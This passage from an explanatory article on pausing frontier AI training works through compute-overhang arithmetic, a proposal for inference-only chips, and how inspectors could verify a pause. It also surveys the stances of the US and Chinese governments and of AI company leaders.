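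A regulator could also let developers resume gradually. Suppose they may double the effective compute of their largest run every three months if the previous model passes its tests. That allows 16-fold growth a year, but hardware and methods are still improving 12-fold a year, so the backlog shrinks by only a quarter each year and takes almost nine years to clear. If developers could triple their compute every three months, they would clear the backlog in about 16 months, but each step would be larger than any they would have taken without a pause.

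Developers can use up the backlog that builds up during a pause only by moving faster than they would have if they had never stopped. A regulator who considers that too dangerous has to leave much of the backlog unused for years. The pause then becomes a long-lasting limit on the speed of development, and anyone who breaks it can make an unusually large jump in capability.

### Chips that run models but can't practically train them

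In October 2026, Holliday, Fithian and their co-authors, more than two dozen researchers in all, published a proposal meant to prevent much of the overhang from building up. During a pause of about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can only run finished models.

Running a model requires calculations in one direction, from the question to the answer. Training also requires working backwards from each error to adjust the model's weights. Holliday says inference-only chips would restrict the operations needed for training, so that even a large number of them could not train a new frontier model efficiently. Governments could go further and have the chips run only models that had passed safety standards. With such chips, people could keep using AI and chipmakers would still have a product to sell.

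The plan depends on how few companies can make advanced chips. According to Fithian, one company in the Netherlands makes all the machines that print the most advanced designs, and one in Germany makes the mirrors for those machines. China can build the next-best type of machine but still needs parts from abroad. A handful of governments could therefore control the supply. He thinks they could greatly slow a superpower that refused to join, but doesn't claim they could stop it.

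This would leave a much smaller overhang than an ordinary pause in training, because chips made during the pause would be of little use for training when it ended. Developers would have only the chips made before the pause, many of which would have worn out, and factories would need time to switch back, so the restart would be gradual even without a rule requiring it. The new training chips could still be far better than the old ones. If hardware improved 1.5-fold a year for ten years, the same money would eventually buy about 58 times as much compute.

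The plan would not stop existing models from becoming more capable in use. Better software around a model can improve its performance without further training, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Cheaper inference would also let companies run more copies of a model and run each for longer, which would add to the state hazard over the ten years.

### What inspectors could see

Training a frontier model is hard to hide. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, in a data centre larger than Central Park. Companies also leave records when they make chips this expensive, sell them and claim tax deductions for them. During the change to inference-only chips, inspectors would have to find most of the older chips and confirm that nobody was training on them. Fithian says the tools for doing this will take time to become reliable.

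It wouldn't matter if a register missed a few chips, but it might if it missed a small percentage. If the world had 10 million chips that could train models, a register that covered 99 percent of them would miss 100,000, about as many as Astra needed. A country that cheated would have to collect most of these and find enough electricity to run them, and other countries would have a good chance of noticing.

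Smaller runs are much easier to hide. A run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the 2025 draft agreement, would need only about 80 chips for a year if each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and spends 40 percent of its time on useful work. A run of 10^25 would need about 800. The low limit that protects best against an unexpectedly dangerous model is therefore the hardest to enforce.

A pause would become harder to enforce each year as training methods improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a run that now takes 100,000 chips with about 400 after five years. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, but over ten years the hardware that inspectors need to find might still shrink from an enormous data centre to something that fits in a single room.

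Some facts would be nearly impossible to verify at any scale, such as whether researchers were hiding a better method or whether a developer had deleted every copy of a model. An agreement can work without that knowledge only if training remains large enough to detect.

### Governments and companies

Neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to a pause. According to Nautilus, both governments have refused to slow AI through regulation, and the Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" it. They have taken some smaller steps. Amodei welcomed the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. He also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies joined voluntarily, advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. A hotline could help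 after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't let either country check what the other is training.

Amodei proposed talks with China in September, but he also wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports. The controls help preserve the lead that lets the United States delay without falling behind. They also make a joint pause less attractive to China, which would be agreeing to stop while it was behind. Global Times had already dismissed his September plan as an attempt to hold China back. Offering China access to inference-only chips might make a joint pause worth accepting, since it would get hardware it can't easily buy or make.

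American companies are also divided. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Altman wants AI progress to be "slower than it otherwise could be" but still rapid, and that he said "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". His colleague Chris Lehane said OpenAI would work with other frontier laboratories with or without government support, and would advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown.

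Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build it safely. That promise would be easiest to keep with a long lead or a verified agreement. Meta could make both harder to get even if it never took the lead, because in the racing model a leader's precautions depend on how close the next team is.
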